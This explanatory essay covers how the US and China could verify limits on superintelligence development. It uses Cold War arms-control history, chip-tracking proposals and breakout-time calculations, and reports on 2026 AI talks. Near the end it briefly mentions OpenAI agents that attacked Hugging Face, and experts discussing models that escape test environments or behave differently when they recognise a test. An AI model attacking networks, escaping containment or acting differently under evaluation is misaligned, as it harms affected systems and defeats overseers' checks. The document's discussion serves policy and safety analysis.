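To limit superintelligence together, the United States and China would each need a way to check that the other was complying. The American and Soviet governments tried and failed to agree on limits for atomic weapons in 1946. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences, and those limits lasted 30 years. Trust was scarce both times, so it explains little of the difference in outcome.

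### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, much of it the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The committee believed that inspectors alone could not police national atomic programmes, because a country with a large civilian industry would already have most of what it needed for a bomb. It wanted an international authority to own the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Any national plant of this kind would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess at a government's intentions. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would face rivals with plants of their own.

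President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to negotiate. On 14 June 1946, Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, adding punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded with a plan to ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up international controls, the reverse of the American order.

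| | American plan | Soviet counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What happens first | Countries accept a survey of their uranium and international control of mines and plants | States ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months |
| What happens later | The United States stops making bombs and gives up the ones it has | States work out how to check on one another |
| Position if the deal collapses halfway | The United States still has its bombs and knows more about Soviet industry | The United States has no bombs and cannot see what the Soviet Union is doing |
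| Punishment | No veto | The veto stays |

Each government had proposed a sequence in which the other took the larger risk. American officials would not give up their main counterweight to the Red Army for a promise they could not check. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered regular inspections, but mainly of plants that governments had declared, which would have been little help in finding secret ones.

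Inspection threatened the Soviet Union more than the United States. The American air force knew so little about Soviet geography that it relied partly on captured German photographs, and a uranium survey would have filled some gaps. An authority with a Western majority would have owned mines and reactors on Soviet territory. Even if everything had gone to plan, American scientists would have had experience building a bomb that Soviet scientists lacked.

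Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and many historians doubt that he would have given it up for any plan. The Americans did little to reassure him, and they exploded a test bomb at Bikini Atoll 17 days after Baruch's speech. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Security Council could not adopt it against Soviet opposition.

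An AI agreement would face the same problem of who acts first. If China had to open its data centres before American laboratories paused, and the agreement then collapsed, the United States would keep its lead and have a list of Chinese sites. Requiring American laboratories to pause first could let China catch up while negotiators argued about inspections. As with the atomic bomb, engineers would keep their knowledge under any agreement.

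### Why missile defence was easier

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended areas each, with up to 100 interceptor missiles per area, and a 1974 protocol cut that to one area each. When the Americans suggested limits in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, saw no sense in restricting weapons that protected people. Over the next few years, both governments came to accept that an enemy could overwhelm a missile defence by adding warheads, probably for less than the defence had cost.

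Neither country had a working nationwide defence to give up. Each could already destroy the other, so an American lead in defensive technology was not yet worth much. Negotiators could therefore set the same limit for both without leaving either in a losing position.

Compliance was also fairly easy to check. A nationwide defence needs enormous radars, which take years to build and which satellites can photograph. The treaty relied on each country's own satellites and other intelligence equipment, so American inspectors did not have to enter Soviet factories. It also forbade each country to interfere with the other's equipment.

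The Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American intelligence spotted it in 1983, before it was in operation, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the breach in 1989. One radar could not cancel the American deterrent, so Washington could safely protest for six years.

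The two governments also signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which went much worse. It had no inspections, and work on biological weapons was far easier to hide. The Soviet Union secretly built a vast weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug developer. Western governments grasped the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989.

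AI partly resembles both cases. Big data centres, like radars, take a long time to build and are visible to satellites, but a small team can develop a better training method in an ordinary building, much as it could a germ culture.

### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) explains why rivals usually fail to agree on arms limits even when arming is expensive for both. An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating. But inspection may also reveal where a state keeps its forces, how they work and where they are weak, which makes the state easier to attack.

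Two rivals can agree to limit development only if each can safely allow enough inspection for the other to catch cheating in time. If either cannot, both will keep arming, even if neither intends to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but kept obstructing the inspectors who might have confirmed it. Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him, and he had some reason to. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed many of those services' buildings. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the great-power arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War. The three cases together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

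Careful design can sometimes let inspectors check compliance without exposing other military secrets. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors stayed outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out. They could measure large containers and X-ray some of them, but they did not tour the production line.

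Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two features of a technology make agreements to limit it harder. Its military and civilian uses may look alike, so inspectors have to look closely. It may also be used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so a close inspection reveals much more than the inspectors came to check. In 2025 Vaynman and Volpe applied this approach to AI, which has both features. The same chips can train a chatbot or a hacking system, and they sit in data centres that may also hold medical records, company secrets and intelligence work.

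Another reason inspecting AI is riskier than inspecting missiles is that an inspector who gets a copy of a model's weights has the model itself. Even a list of data centres has military value to a government considering sabotage.

Closed societies usually give up more secrecy than open ones when they accept inspections. During the Cold War, Americans published a great deal about their forces that the Soviets kept secret about theirs, so a Soviet leader could reasonably think that equal inspections would give Washington more new information. But democracies resist inspection too. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars samples from being sent abroad for analysis. American AI companies would probably lobby for similar protection.

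Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to reduce the exposure in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It works in four steps:

1. Each chip occasionally records a short fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
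4. The developer shows that each fingerprint matches a permitted training run, using computers that both sides trust to redo small parts of the calculation.

Inspectors would need to check relatively few chips. If a developer diverted 1% of its chips to a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. However, this method only detects misuse of chips that inspectors know about, so a careful cheat would use chips hidden from them.

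### How long a breakout would take

Breakout means leaving or cheating on an agreement and gaining the forbidden capability before others can respond. Suppose an agreement forbids a training run that needs 10²⁷ operations, and a government has hidden some chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice. The time it needs is:

operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

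With 10,000 chips, this takes 10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250 million seconds, or about 7.9 years. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 9.5 months.

Algorithmic progress shortens these times, because better methods reach the same result with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued after the agreement, a government that began its secret run later would finish it much faster:

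| Hidden chips | Run begins now | Run begins in 2 years | Run begins in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 12 months | 45 days |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 36 days | 4.5 days |
| 1 million | 29 days | 3.6 days | 11 hours |

A party cheating on an agreement with 10,000 chips would do best to wait two years before starting. It would then finish about three years from now, whereas a party that started today with today's methods would need about eight years. Inspectors who planned on eight years would therefore have almost five years less than they expected.

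An agreement is safe only if detection and response together take less time than breakout. If inspectors and spies have a 10% chance of finding a hidden site in any month, and governments then need three months to confirm the finding and act, they would have to find the site within 6.5 months to stop a 9.5-month run. They would have about a 50% chance of doing so. Raising that to 90% would require a 30% chance of finding the site each month. They would be too late to stop the 36-day run even if they found the site on the first day.

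Hiding 100,000 chips would not be easy. They would draw about 150 megawatts including cooling, as much as a small city, and the people who bought and installed them would have to keep the secret. But 10,000 chips could fit in an ordinary industrial building. If American prosecutors are right that one scheme diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China, it may have moved about 60,000 chips, enough to finish the training run in 16 months.

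A verified agreement would depend on knowing where the chips are, but export controls give Chinese buyers a reason to hide them. The controls also help with verification, because they make new advanced chips scarce in China and have taught American agencies a lot about the supply chain. TSMC and three memory makers could tell inspectors where most new chips went. Output from Huawei's factories would be harder to track, since inspectors would have to count production that Beijing has good reason to conceal.

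Inspections could also leave China less safe than the United States, even if they were equally accurate in both countries. Suppose China has the equivalent of 2 million H100s and the United States has 14 million, in line with the estimated ratio of seven to one. If inspectors lose track of 1% of each country's chips, China could be hiding 20,000 and the United States 140,000. With those chips, the forbidden training run would take China four years and the United States less than seven months. China could therefore fairly demand stricter accounting of American chips than of its own.

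Declared chips raise a bigger problem, because a government that openly leaves the agreement can use all of them. On the same figures, China's 2 million chips could do the forbidden run in about two weeks and America's 14 million in about two days. Real training would take longer, since no developer can easily make millions of chips in scattered buildings work on one model. Even so, both countries would remain close to breakout if the agreement let huge data centres keep running chatbots. The agreement would have to lock those chips somehow, or rely on each side knowing that the other could restart just as fast.

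### What current proposals do to the balance

The way negotiators write a limit determines who gains from it.

| Limit | Effect on the gap in models | Who is likelier to object |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides stop training more capable models | It stays where it is | The follower, if it expects to catch up |
| Nobody may go above a ceiling somewhat higher than today's best model | It closes once both reach the ceiling | The leader |
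| Both sides advance at the same slower pace | The leader stays as many times more capable, and the follower needs longer to make up the difference | The follower |
| Each country gets the same amount of compute | It probably narrows | The leader |

Slowing the pace of development looks like the fairest option, but it may be the hardest one to persuade Beijing to accept. If an agreement made capability double every 12 months instead of every six, China's six-month lag would grow to a year, even though the American lead in capability would stay the same.

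The most detailed proposal for a halt is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, far below what today's leading models required, and would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold, so unmonitored clusters would be too slow for large training runs.

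The threshold is deliberately low. If the dangerous training run needs 10²⁷ operations, a ceiling of 10²⁴ leaves a thousandfold safety margin. With the computing requirement halving every eight months, better algorithms would use up that margin in under seven years. MIRI therefore wants to ban some AI research as well as large training runs. The research ban closes an important loophole but makes the treaty much harder to verify, because inspectors would have to find out what small groups of researchers were working on. Interviews and whistleblower protection could help, though probably less in a Chinese laboratory under state supervision than in California.

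MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so the United States would keep its lead in models but lose the chance to make that lead decisive. China might accept this if it expected chip controls to leave it further behind every year. The United States might accept it if it thought theft or Chinese engineering would soon erase its lead, or if its leaders came to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence. Neither government holds these beliefs firmly enough to sign today, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not exist.

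The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026) proposes a joint slowdown by the two countries. A slowdown gives up less than a halt would, since both economies continue to get better AI and researchers can study more advanced systems as they appear. But it is harder to police, because inspectors have to tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones instead of looking for any large run, and that requires seeing more of what each laboratory does. A slowdown also has to keep China in a position it finds acceptable year after year.

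Follower states have sometimes accepted an unequal limit. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to a battleship fleet 60% as large as the American or British one. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made the smaller Japanese fleet safer close to home. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had decided that it would no longer accept a smaller fleet. In a similar AI agreement, China could accept fewer chips or weaker models in return for American limits on submarine tracking, missile defence or other capabilities that threaten its nuclear deterrent.

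Verification hardware could support a halt, a slowdown or a cap on compute. Aarne and Petrie's security processors could enforce limits on training as well as the promises about how a state uses its AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check an agreement. One uses security features built into the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Using several methods matters because either government might secretly find a flaw in any one of them. Some of the devices do not exist yet, and engineers have not tested others against a state determined to defeat them, so an agreement in the next year or two would have to rely mostly on inspectors, purchase records and spies.

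Punishing a country that cheats is no easier than it was in 1946. MIRI's draft would let members respond to violations with measures as severe as disabling the AI facilities involved. This resembles the threats behind MAIM, with a treaty to justify them. Disabling a nuclear power's facilities could start the war the treaty was supposed to prevent. Baruch's demand to remove the veto had the same weakness, since a Security Council vote would not have made fighting the Soviet Union any safer.

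The more believable penalty is that the other parties resume development. Suppose a cheat begins a 9.5-month run on 100,000 hidden chips and its rival finds out after six months. If the rival can use 2 million declared chips, it could finish a run of the same size in about two weeks, three months ahead of the cheat. A government that expects this has little reason to cheat. But the penalty works only if the rival has kept its engineers and chips ready, and the other side will see this as preparation for a breakout of its own.

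### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks are far more modest. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, President Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi, however, said at the White House on 24 September that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

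The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

The two governments used different names for the AI agreement. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use this term instead of artificial intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council as confirming a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also used "artificial intelligence". "Super intelligence"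 is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the governments are negotiating limits on AI far more capable than humans.

They differ more seriously over where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* for the November round to define major risks and severe loss of control. It also called for rules that would make reporting over the telephone line compulsory, covering which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if they don't.

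The White House fact sheet did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a swarm like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face threatened Chinese networks, Beijing would want to know within hours. But a useful warning would have to describe what the agents could do. Washington might not want to reveal that about an unreleased American model, so the inspection trade-off applies to a voluntary phone call too.

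Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

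Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress AI.

The next day, Bessent described the most specific result, an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This appears to go further than Xi's November 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is still a promise about the use of AI, not its development, and it is hard to check because an outsider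 cannot see whether a commander studied an AI's recommendation or approved it in two seconds.

The two governments have announced no limits on how large a model either country may train, how fast it may improve its models or how many chips it may own. That is probably why they could agree. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods can reduce a shared danger while leaving each country's relative strength almost unchanged. Meanwhile, the United States kept trying to stay ahead, tightening chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

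The Cold War gives some reason to start with small agreements. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could risk war, and they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty eight months later. But they had been negotiating limits on missiles since 1969, and no such negotiation on AI is under way.

Specialists expect little more for now. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings event in October at which James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said, explaining that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Matt Sheehan thought technical exchanges could still help, for example on building test environments that a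 model cannot escape and on testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the governments begin by discussing incidents that are already public, which would reveal no secrets, and share more over time.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariff cuts to settle.
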